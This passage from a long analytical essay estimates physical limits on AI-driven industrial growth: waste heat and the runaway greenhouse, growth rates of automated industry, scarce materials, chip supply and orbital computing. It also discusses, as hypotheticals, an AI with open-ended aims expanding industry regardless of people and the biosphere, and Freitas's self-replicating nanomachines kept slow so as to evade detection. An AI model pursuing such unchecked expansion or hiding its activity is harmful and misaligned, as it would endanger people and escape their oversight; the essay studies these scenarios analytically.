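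The heat that people release already warms cities. Luke Howard, an early student of London's climate, was puzzled that the city was not much warmer than the countryside, given how much heat its people and fires released. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review, revisits this puzzle and estimates that the heat could warm the air by 1.4 °C an hour if nothing carried it away. Wind helps to remove this heat, and a large data centre depends on it too. A data centre that releases 100 megawatts on a ten-hectare site sheds 1,000 W/m², about four times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs per square metre on average.

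### Solar power and dark panels

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because these sources only redirect heat that the Sun delivers anyway. But solar panels do add some heat, because they are darker than much of the land they would cover and absorb light that the Earth would otherwise reflect.

The heat that solar panels add depends on where they are. The climate model in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023) has oceans that reflect 7% of the sunlight that hits them and land that reflects up to 35%. Suppose 100 joules of sunlight fall on the brightest land, a desert, which absorbs 65. A panel that reflects 10% would absorb 90. If it sends 20 away as electricity, 70 stay in the desert, 5 more than without the panel. The other 20 become heat where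 the electricity is used. The Earth therefore absorbs 25 more joules to get 20 joules of electricity, or 1.25 joules of added heat for each joule of electricity.

A fission or fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 joules of heat to the Earth for each joule of electricity it produced. A solar panel floating on the ocean would add none, because it would reflect slightly more light than the water.

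Goldblatt and Watson estimate that making all land as dark as the ocean would add 5 W/m², which would eventually warm the Earth by about 4 °C. Solar panels covering all the land could supply around 5,700 TW of electricity at 20% efficiency. Nuclear plants with the same output would add 28 W/m². Solar power could therefore support a larger industry than nuclear power for the same warming, and a far larger one if the panels were at sea.

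Covering land with solar panels changes the climate in other ways. Panels don't cool the air by evaporating water, as plants do. They also change how wind moves over the ground, and power lines move energy from sunny regions to the places that use the electricity, where it becomes heat. Balbi and Lingam cite studies in which solar farms warmed their surroundings and others in which they cooled them, and they warn that nobody can confidently extend these results to a planet covered in panels.

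### The "Kelvin limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith estimate when steadily growing energy use would reach five limits. The time to reach each limit is k ÷ r, where r is the growth rate and k depends mainly on the logarithm of the ratio between the limit and the starting energy use. The table gives their results for growth of 15% a year, with a second column that starts from the energy use of data centres alone.

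| Limit | What happens | Years from world energy use | Years from data centres alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable supply | Demand equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 60 | 100 |
| Kelvin | Added heat brings the Earth to 100 °C | 67 | 106 |
| Non-renewable supply | The oceans' deuterium runs out | 147 | 186 |
| Dyson | Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 204 | 243 |
| Asimov | Reaching new stars in time would take travel at the speed of light | 237 | 276 |

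The Asimov limit follows from geometry. The number of stars within a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the radius must grow by 5% a year for the energy supply to grow by 15% a year. Once the radius reaches 20 light-years, 5% growth means expanding by one light-year a year, which is the speed of light.

Nachtrieb and Smith's well-known result is the Kelvin limit, reached after 67 years of growth. Like their other results, it assumes that the world's entire energy use, 633 EJ a year, grows at the recent rate for data centres. Starting instead from the roughly 1.75 EJ a year that data centres use adds ln(633 ÷ 1.75) ÷ 0.15, or 39 years, to every limit. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, mistakenly assumes that the calculation already starts from data centres' energy use alone. It also points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached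 100 °C.

The formula's starting temperature is also a problem. To get their k of 10, Nachtrieb and Smith have to start from 255 K, the temperature of a black ball with no atmosphere, and heat it to 373 K, which takes 435,000 TW. Starting from the real surface temperature of 288 K takes 220,000 TW, so the limit arrives four to five years sooner. The difference is small because an industry growing at 15% a year doubles in less than five years.

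If data centres grew by 15% a year from 55 GW, they would use 1,200 TW in about 67 years. If all of that were added heat, it would eventually warm the Earth by about 2 °C.

Nachtrieb and Smith's own simulation has no heat limit. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion keeps energy use growing until the deuterium runs out in 2200, more than a century after the Kelvin limit.

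### Earlier estimates, and a deadline of 6.5 years

Scientists have worried about added heat for more than half a century. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that it could rival the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner examined whether it would limit growth on any civilisation's home planet. In 2008 the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson projected that trends like today's would warm the Earth by about 10 °C in 350 years.

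Chaisson's estimate is easy to check. Without feedbacks, warming the Earth by 10 °C takes about 17,800 TW. Energy use that starts at 20 TW and grows by 2% a year would reach that level in 340 years, and at 15% a year it would take 45 years. The estimates differ mostly in their assumed growth rate for energy use.

Balbi and Lingam estimated the longest time that a growing civilisation could stay on its planet. They placed the planet as far from its star as liquid oceans allow, which gave it the most room to warm. With energy use growing 1% a year, the planet still overheated within 1,000 years, and the result is broadly similar for many kinds of star.

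A much shorter deadline comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They write that heat from human activity will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and they propose AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary". Their calculation has three steps:

- The Earth is 0.3 °C below a warming of 1.5 °C, and each degree takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so 1.42 × 10^23 joules remain.
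- The Earth now absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates, which they convert to 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year.
- Dividing the remaining heat by the yearly gain gives 6.5 years.

The division is correct, but greenhouse gases cause nearly all of that imbalance, as Zhu and Zhu partly acknowledge. The calculation has no term for AI's heat, which they call a minor factor today. All human energy use releases about 6.3 × 10^20 joules a year, under 3% of the heat the Earth gains each year. Data centres release 1.75 × 10^18 joules a year. Switching them all off would postpone the deadline by about four and a half hours, counting only the heat they release.

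Zhu and Zhu also describe a future in which AI's heat shortens the time to four or five years. Data centres would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW from now on for that to happen, or 10 to 20 times the world's total energy use. The 1.5 °C threshold is also doubtful. Governments chose it as a target, and although the risks rise with every fraction of a degree, nobody has shown that ecosystems everywhere collapse at that point. The world could well pass 1.5 °C within a few years, but carbon dioxide would be the cause. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) nevertheless repeats the deadline and describes the whole imbalance as waste heat.

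### The runaway greenhouse

The Kelvin limit assumes that a hotter Earth always radiates more. Beyond a certain temperature, water vapour stops this from happening.

Heat radiates to space from the height where the air above is thin enough to let it through. On a very warm, wet planet, that height is in the upper air, where the temperature depends almost entirely on how water condenses. Extra heat at the surface evaporates more water, which thickens the atmosphere from below, but the layer that radiates to space stays at the same temperature. The planet therefore can't radiate more than a fixed maximum, called the Simpson–Nakajima limit. If it absorbs more heat than that, it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse.

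*Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026) puts the limit at about 295 W/m², compared with earlier values of 291 and 282. Since the Earth now absorbs 239 W/m², it could apparently shed 43 to 56 W/m² of added heat, or 22,000 to 29,000 TW.

The real margin is probably smaller, because a wetter atmosphere also absorbs more sunlight. The new model reaches the runaway limit with 7.1% more sunlight than the Earth gets now, at a surface temperature of about 52 °C. In that state, today's sunlight would supply 275 of the 295 W/m² (295 ÷ 1.071). Added heat would have to supply only the other 20 W/m², or about 10,000 TW. The Kelvin limit is more than 40 times as high.

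That model treats the atmosphere as a single column of moist air. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) uses a three-dimensional model, in which dry air sinks over the subtropics and lets more heat escape. The simulated planet stayed stable until average sunlight reached about 375 W/m², compared with 341 today. If the Earth absorbed 70–80% of the difference, that would be equivalent to adding 24 to 27 W/m² of heat, or 12,000 to 14,000 TW. Chaverot and colleagues found a similar threshold for an Earth with continents and carbon dioxide, but they used a later version of the same model, so their result is not independent confirmation. Clouds remain the largest uncertainty.

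These thresholds come from models that make the Sun brighter, not ones that add heat at the surface. But astronomers already combine the two kinds of heating. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) describes planets that would keep their oceans under starlight alone but lose them because tides also heat their interiors.

Heat from fusion adds to the energy the Earth has to radiate, so a large enough fusion industry could start a runaway greenhouse. Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter without adding to that energy. Goldblatt and Watson therefore think that burning fossil fuels is very unlikely to start a runaway greenhouse, though they couldn't rule it out completely. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) likewise found that no plausible amount of greenhouse gas from human activity would start one.

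Reversing a runaway greenhouse would require cutting the heat well below the threshold that triggers it. Chaverot and colleagues simulated a runaway on an ocean planet without carbon dioxide, using 400 W/m² of sunlight. Once the surface had reached 96 °C, reducing the sunlight to 375 W/m² did not cool it, but 350 W/m² did. An industry that had triggered a runaway might have to shut down most of its power plants, or block a good deal of sunlight, to restore the oceans.

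### Boiling the oceans

The Earth's water has a mass of about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms. Heating it from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10^26 joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3.2 × 10^27. The total is nearly 4 × 10^27 joules, or about one four-thousandth of the energy in the oceans' deuterium. An AI with fusion plants, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would have more than enough fuel to boil the oceans.

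As the water boiled, the steam would add to the pressure of the atmosphere and raise the boiling point above 100 °C. Some liquid would remain until the surface reached 374 °C, when the atmosphere would weigh about 270 times as much as it does now. The energy needed is of the same order as if all the water boiled at 100 °C.

| Added heat | Time to boil the oceans if no heat escaped | Likely outcome |
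|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 6 million years | The Earth radiates the heat after warming by about 0.03 °C |
| 1,200 TW | 106,000 years | The Earth radiates the heat after warming by about 2 °C |
| 20,000 TW | 6,300 years | The oceans evaporate over 10,000 years or more |
| 435,000 TW | 290 years | The oceans evaporate in about 300 years |
| 13 million TW | 10 years | The oceans evaporate in about 10 years |

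At 20,000 TW, much of the heat would escape to space, and only the excess would evaporate water. Chaverot and colleagues found an excess of 12 to 25 W/m² during most of their main simulation. At that rate, the oceans would take 10,000 to 21,000 years to evaporate.

Boiling the oceans within a decade would take about 75 times the sunlight reaching the Earth. A runaway greenhouse would need far less power, but it would act so slowly that an industry doubling every year could move into space long before the water was gone. The heat would threaten people much sooner. Based on Zhu and Zhu's figure for the heat needed per degree of warming, 20,000 TW would add enough heat each year to warm the Earth by about 1.3 °C. Much of the planet could be too hot to live on within ten years.

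### Machines that need no biosphere

A system that did not need plants, people or oceans could let the Earth get much hotter, but the planet could still radiate only about 295 W/m² as long as it kept its water. According to Goldblatt and Watson, the surface in a full runaway stops warming only at around 1,400 K, when it glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. The newer model gives a figure closer to 1,800 K, though that model is unreliable at such temperatures. Factories would not survive this heat, because aluminium melts at 933 K and silicon at 1,687 K.

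A dry Earth with a thin atmosphere would radiate heat better. At 100 °C it could shed about 435,000 TW of added heat, which makes the Kelvin limit a fair estimate for a planet that has lost its water. At 150 °C it could shed about 800,000 TW. But lifting the water out of the Earth's gravity would take at least 9 × 10^28 joules, more than 20 times the energy needed to boil it.

Hot surroundings are also bad for computing. Keeping a chip at 350 K on a planet at 500 K takes a refrigerator that uses at least 0.43 joules for every joule of heat it removes, and that energy also becomes heat. Even an AI that didn't care about living things would therefore have reason to keep the Earth fairly cool, or to put its computers somewhere else.

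### Reflecting sunlight

The Earth could shed more heat from industry if it absorbed less from the Sun. If it reflected 31% of sunlight instead of 30%, it would absorb 3.4 W/m² less, and industry could add about 1,700 TW of heat without raising the planet's average temperature.

Goldblatt and Watson discuss a design for millions of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun that would block 1.8% of sunlight. They put the effect at about 6 W/m², but the Earth would have reflected 30% of that light anyway, so the reduction in absorbed sunlight is closer to 4.3 W/m². That would offset about 2,200 TW of added heat, or 110 times the world's current energy use. The shades would probably last only decades and need continual replacement. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could be used instead, but they would fall out much sooner. If replacement stopped while the industry kept running,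 the postponed warming would arrive quickly.

Shading the Earth could make room for at most 122,000 TW of extra heat, and only by blocking all sunlight. Far less shading would already harm crops and reduce the output of solar panels on the ground. A shade made of solar panels might be more useful. If it blocked 1.8% of the Earth's sunlight, it would intercept about 3,100 TW, and computers on the shade could use the electricity and radiate nearly all their heat directly into space.

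## How fast automated industry could grow, and from what materials

World energy use would reach 1,200 TW, enough to warm the planet by roughly 2 °C, after about six doublings. That would take about six months if energy use doubled every month, or about 60 years if it doubled every ten years.

Growth as fast as Shulman expects would require robots and AI to replace nearly all workers. Mines, factories and power stations would then form a self-replicating industry, one that can produce all the parts of a copy of itself. Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that might follow. The amount of new machinery that machines can make in a year limits how fast this growth could be.

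### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this growth to come in three stages. They describe their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, as a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phones or other sensors, advises them as they work and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They reach this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs. These gains probably overlap, since good workers are productive partly because they work at good firms. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and machines.

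In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The number of factory robots worldwide most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think that with present physical technology but plenty of AI to run it, the number of robots could double in about a year, although at one point in their appendix they settle on a few years. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

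Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they make more of something. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could make twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past experience in other industries that the cost would halve after every one to five doublings. If it halved after every three, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years, so this pattern must break down at some point.

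The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny parts. Small machines can copy themselves faster because they have more surface area per gram through which to take in material. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare the machines to fruit flies, which have brains and can double in days.

Davidson and Hadshar also try to estimate these speeds by extrapolation. If 5% of the Earth's sunlight powered humanoid robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times as many as companies have built. By then, their number would double every few days under a cautious estimate of how costs would fall, in hours under a middle estimate, and in less than a second under an aggressive one. No factory could build a robot from raw ore in under a second, so the extrapolation is poor evidence for any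 particular speed. As they point out, it also leaves out the mines, power stations and buildings that robots need.

### The fastest steady growth

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts instead from what American industry already needs to make its products. It summarises the results for general readers, and Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the calculations.

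The data come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry might give the electricity that aluminium smelters use for each dollar of metal they sell. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

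The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. A toy economy with two industries shows how this Von Neumann growth rate works. Suppose that:

- a machine in a steelworks makes two tonnes of steel a year;
- a machine in a workshop makes one new machine a year, from one tonne of steel;
- machines never wear out, and they need nothing else.

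To make one machine a year, this economy needs one machine in a workshop and half a machine's time in a steelworks. That takes 1.5 machines in total, so the economy can grow at a rate of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 a year, and double in just over a year. It grows this fast only if a third of its machines make steel. With 300 machines, 100 would make 200 tonnes of steel and the other 200 would turn it into 200 new machines. If only 30 made steel, there would be enough for 60 new machines, and most of the workshop machines would be idle.

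The full calculation does the same for 398 industries. It looks for the largest growth rate λ for which

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where x lists the output of every industry. The table A gives the goods that each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for equipment that wears out, and B gives the buildings and equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. The solution also gives the best mix of industries. Machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States now, and construction about 20% instead of 5%.

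### About a year with present methods

With free labour and factories run as they are today, the American economy could double in 1.1 years. Robots could run factories for longer hours, so the table below shows two faster cases. In one, plants work around the clock but stop for repairs and cooling, as in a wartime emergency. In the other, they never stop, which is an upper limit. Each row adds a cost to those in the rows above it.

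| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, with stops | Doubling time | Growth rate, never stopping | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 a year | 10 months | 1.38 a year | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
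| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

#### Robots

The cost of robots makes little difference to how fast the economy could grow, because robots would be cheap compared with the value of their work. A humanoid robot that cost $30,000 and did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. If robot bodies cost ten times as much, and AI needed ten times as much computing to replace a worker, the economy would still double in 18 months with stops.

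#### Ore and fuel

As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Over the first few doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. Together with a smaller increase for iron, this would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of industry.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. If industry switched to solar power with batteries, at prices expected for 2030, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 per year. The doubling time would be about 18 months even before construction delays, so the 12 months in the table look too short for an economy without fossil fuels. Those batteries also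 store only four hours of electricity, which would not keep a factory running through the night. Binder accepts that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

#### Construction, and a factory built in 168 days

While a factory is under construction, the steel and machines in it produce nothing. This matters little in an economy that grows by 3% a year, but one that doubles every ten months could more than double in the two years a large plant may take to build.

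Tesla built its factory in Shanghai in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so in a 168-day project materials sit unused for an average of about half that time, or three months. If all buildings went up that fast and equipment took about five weeks to arrive and install, the growth rate would be 0.70 a year instead of 0.79. If buildings took two years, the rate would be 0.59, and the doubling time would be only about two months longer than with 168-day construction.

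Tesla's Shanghai factory is good evidence that a large plant can be built in under six months. It is weaker evidence that an economy could build all its plants that quickly, because Tesla could buy steel, tools and parts from existing suppliers, while an industry that doubled every year would have to double its suppliers too.

#### Consumption

Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. An automated economy that consumed half would double every 20 months, according to Binder. Rivalry between countries could push the share consumed down. If two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

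### The first doubling

The United States could not grow at these rates immediately, because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine makers, just as the toy economy had too few steelworks. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore calculates the quickest route from today's economy to the best mix of industries without letting anyone's consumption fall.

Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities would be slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Without construction delays, utilities would take 2.4 years to double, even with plants running around the clock. With half-year delays and half of all output going into investment, they would take 4.3 years. The next doubling would take only 2.3 years, because by then the economy would have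 most of the heavy industry it needed.

Taking apart old buildings and equipment would hardly help. Most of them still serve people's needs, and a house contains little that is useful in a factory. But an automated industry could start small. In a simpler model from the same essay, if investors put 0.1% of national income into the industry each year, it could match the rest of the economy in about 12 years. With 13% a year, it would take about five years.

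These results give a rough date for when world energy use would reach 1,730 TW, or one percent of the Earth's sunlight. The world uses 20 TW now, so its energy use would have to double 6.4 times. If it followed the American schedule and later doublings took 14 months each, it would reach that level about 12 years after full automation. If people consumed enough to stretch the later doublings to 26 months, it would take about 16 years. In either case, governments would have time to notice the growth but little time to negotiate over it.

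### Changing the methods

So far the robots have copied methods designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for better methods among those industry uses now or used in the past, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

Factories without people need no offices, canteens, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. AI could also run every plant more like the best ones, which produce about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. However, only part of that gap comes from things AI could copy.

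Machines could also be less durable. A company that expects slow growth is right to buy a machine that lasts 30 years. But in an economy that doubles every year, total output would grow about a billionfold in that time, so the machine's share of it would be negligible for nearly all of its working life. It would be better to build a cheaper, less durable machine sooner.

Older production methods may also help automated industry grow faster. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Since then, companies have spent heavily on machines to save wages, and the highest growth rate that American methods would allow has more than halved. Robots would make labour cheap again, so the calculation lets 97 industries choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

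Construction delays become more important as everything else speeds up. If machines produce their own value in new machines at a rate of a per year, and each new machine takes τ years to start work, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

With *a* = 2 and no delay, the growth rate would be 2 per year. A six-month delay reduces it to 1.13. Doubling the machines' productivity then raises it to only 1.71, because new machines still take six months to arrive. Robots could shorten many delays by working at night, but they would still have to heat a furnace lining slowly enough to keep it from cracking.

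The savings from cheaper, shorter-lived machines are especially uncertain because the limits on how far each type of machine could change came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and rest on engineering judgement rather than measurements. Removing offices and other facilities for people is a much safer assumption. Combined with shorter construction delays, it gives a doubling time of about nine months.

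### How fast solar power could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does not discuss new technology until its fourth part, which is about energy. Any industry that runs on solar power has to use some of that power to make more panels. The energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy used to build it. If the payback time is T, the power supply cannot grow faster than 1 ÷ T, so its doubling time is at least 0.693 × T. Present solar farms have a payback time of about a year.

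Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. The proposed design would last one year. It is a plastic film, weighing 100 grams per square metre, that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs sunlight very strongly, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

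At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 W/m² over day and night. A solar film with 25% efficiency would deliver about 40 W/m² after losses from dust, heat and wiring. Making a square metre of the film takes 4.08 million joules.

4,080,000 J ÷ 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

Including cables and voltage converters raises the payback time to 1.7 days. Batteries, long power lines and the factories that make all these parts lengthen it further.

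| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, by day only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, by day only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste nearly half the electricity, but iron ore takes very little energy to obtain. Over long distances the batteries are worth including, because a power line without them has to carry all the current at midday and none at night, which takes 2.5 times as much metal as a line with a steady current. At 3,000 km, even the design with batteries has a payback time of 28 days.

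The energy used to build factories matters more here than in ordinary energy accounts, which spread it over decades of production. In an industry that doubles every 13 days, the average smelter is less than three weeks old, so its construction energy is spread over little metal. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before making its metal has taken as much energy as building the cell did. For the 1,000 km design with batteries, counting the factories raises the doubling time from 7 days to 13, and counting the time needed to build them raises it to 16. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, the doubling time would be about a month.

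A growth timescale of weeks is plausible if the parts work, but nobody has built the system. The battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the design needs it to last a year. Claude also sized the factories and estimated that most would take two or three weeks to build. Growing this fast would also require every shipment between factories to be quick.

The result also applies only to energy. With existing methods and factories stripped of everything meant for people, the economy could double in about seven months. If energy were free, doubling would still take five and a half months, because the economy would need more machine tools, steel and vehicles. To double the whole economy in weeks, engineers would have to redesign those industries as thoroughly as the solar panel.

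### Bacteria and nanomachines

The microbes that Shulman cites can double in 12 hours, but they make only more microbes, not power lines or chips.

Making ordinary machines smaller might give some of the same advantage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop at one fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most machines finish a smaller part sooner. The small shops would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. But ovens and electric motors do not scale down as well.

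Nanomachines would still need energy. If they used electricity where they collected it, they could avoid batteries and power lines, and their energy supply might double in a few days. Moving power across a continent would require much the same cables as any other industry needs, and the doubling time would probably return to weeks.

In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas considered an extreme case in which self-replicating nanomachines consume all living matter. He calculated that the chemical processing would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. Machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish, while faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. Machines designed to stay hidden would therefore have to work well below the speed of bacteria. A system designed without regard to detection or the climate could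 go faster.

### Which materials run short

The Earth's crust contains plenty of silicon, iron and aluminium, but the thin solar design also uses several much rarer elements. The table gives the amounts needed to build it at four sizes, in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that miners could work profitably today. The last column shows reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW (all land) | Reserves | Reserves used up at |
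|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

At 18 TW, about the world's present energy use, no material runs out. Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, run out first, before 100 TW. Seawater contains far more iodine than the land deposits, but extracting it would be more expensive. Caesium would be harder to find, so engineers would probably have to use a different perovskite recipe or another type of solar cell.

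Tin and nickel run short at around 500 TW. Nearly all the nickel goes into batteries. Known deposits of every quality hold at least 350 million tonnes of nickel, and loose lumps of ore on one region of the Pacific sea floor hold about 270 million more. Together these would be enough for the batteries up to about 2,400 TW, so an industry that covered all the land would need batteries with less nickel.

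Copper is easier to replace. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to conduct as well, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which is acceptable in most factories.

Mining poorer copper ore would also help for a while. The ore that miners dig contained about 2% copper in 1900 and now contains about 0.5%. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, with no separate grains of ore to pick out, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

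Iron reserves would supply about half the iron needed for the largest system, but known deposits of all qualities would supply all of it. There might not be enough dysprosium, a metal that lets strong magnets work at high temperatures, to build the robots. They could use motors without it, but those motors would be somewhat heavier or perform somewhat worse.

All these amounts are for building the system once. Since the panels last only a year, the industry would have to recover nearly all the metal from old ones, or it would need the same amounts again every year. Davidson and Hadshar are probably right that shortages would not stop growth, because a capable worker can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, as the human body is. But an industry that doubled every few weeks would have very little time to switch materials.

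### Chip factories

A critic of Binder's results thought doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of the expansion. Chip plants depend on thousands of specialised tools and very pure materials, supplied by companies in several countries. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries that would share power in a world that depended on this supply chain.

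Binder, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. This holds for an economy that already has the right mix of factories. But Binder had not examined chips in detail, and said the tables might hide a shortage by averaging chips with other products. An advanced wafer also takes about 90 days to pass through a factory.

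Robots may not need the best chips. Manufacturers could probably expand production of older chips more easily, and these would run the same programs but use more electricity. The reply also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, chips could slow growth considerably, at least until software improved.

Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but an AI that wants as much computing as possible would need chips for more than running robots. An eight-processor server and its share of the data centre cost about $425,000 and use 12 kilowatts, which works out to about $35 per watt. At that price, servers using 6 PW would cost about $210,000 trillion, more than 4,000 times the value of all the buildings and equipment in the United States (about $50 trillion). That US total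 would have to double 12 times to match the cost of the servers.

This suggests that making chips could take far more industry than making solar panels, though it is not a forecast of the cost, because prices would fall a long way over 12 doublings. The best plan would probably be to build mines, steelworks and machine-tool factories first and switch to chips near the end. *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to other goods, arguing that a planner should spend most of the time building the industries that grow fastest, whatever it finally wants to produce. An AI would still have to learn early on how to build chip factories quickly, or the switch could take years.

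### Land and permission

Solar panels producing 100 TW at 40 W/m² would cover 2.5 million square kilometres, nearly 2% of the world's land. Deserts could hold that many panels. A petawatt would need 25 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of North America, and people live on or farm much of the land it would take up. Floating panels would avoid using this land, but the thin film is designed for dry ground, and a version that survived waves would be heavier.

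The fastest estimates also assume no delays for permits. Like Shulman, Binder expects at least one government to accept the robots, so regulation would delay growth but not prevent it. This argument is persuasive for a country with its own ores and factories, but weaker for one that has to import chips, because the few countries that make chips could refuse to sell them. Those countries would have to agree to refuse, though, and each could profit by breaking the agreement.

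### A limit is not a forecast

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can grow with a given set of methods. Better methods could allow faster growth, while poor planning, wars, strikes or a lack of interest could keep growth far below this rate. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the results. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the results show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

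The calculations of how fast automated industry could grow assume that machines can already do all the necessary work, and don't estimate the probability that they will. Jones and Tonetti, who model automation as gradual and leave some tasks as weak links that limit output, find that faster growth would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Both results can be right because they assume different amounts of automation.

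Binder allows for a few tasks that only people can do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people, assuming they could learn the work and wanted to do it. That growth would raise energy use from 20 TW to 400 TW, which is less than a quarter of the power in one percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Even a small share of work that only people can do could therefore limit growth if it lasted.

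The calculated growth rates also depend on reinvesting most of what the machines make. People might decide they had enough, or spend the gains on homes, travel and care. An AI with open-ended aims would have less reason to stop, so its industry could grow at closer to the maximum rate than one that people ran for themselves. At first, though, it would depend on the same slow-to-build power stations and chip factories as everyone else.

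## What computing costs in Earth orbit

A computer in orbit needs no land, power lines or cooling water, and it radiates most of its heat into space. If a superintelligence could put its chips there cheaply, the Earth's limited capacity to shed heat would no longer cap its computing. Several companies now plan orbital data centres, which are solar-powered satellites that carry computing hardware. Published estimates of their cost, excluding chips, range from less than half to about eight times that of a data centre on Earth.

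### How an orbital data centre works

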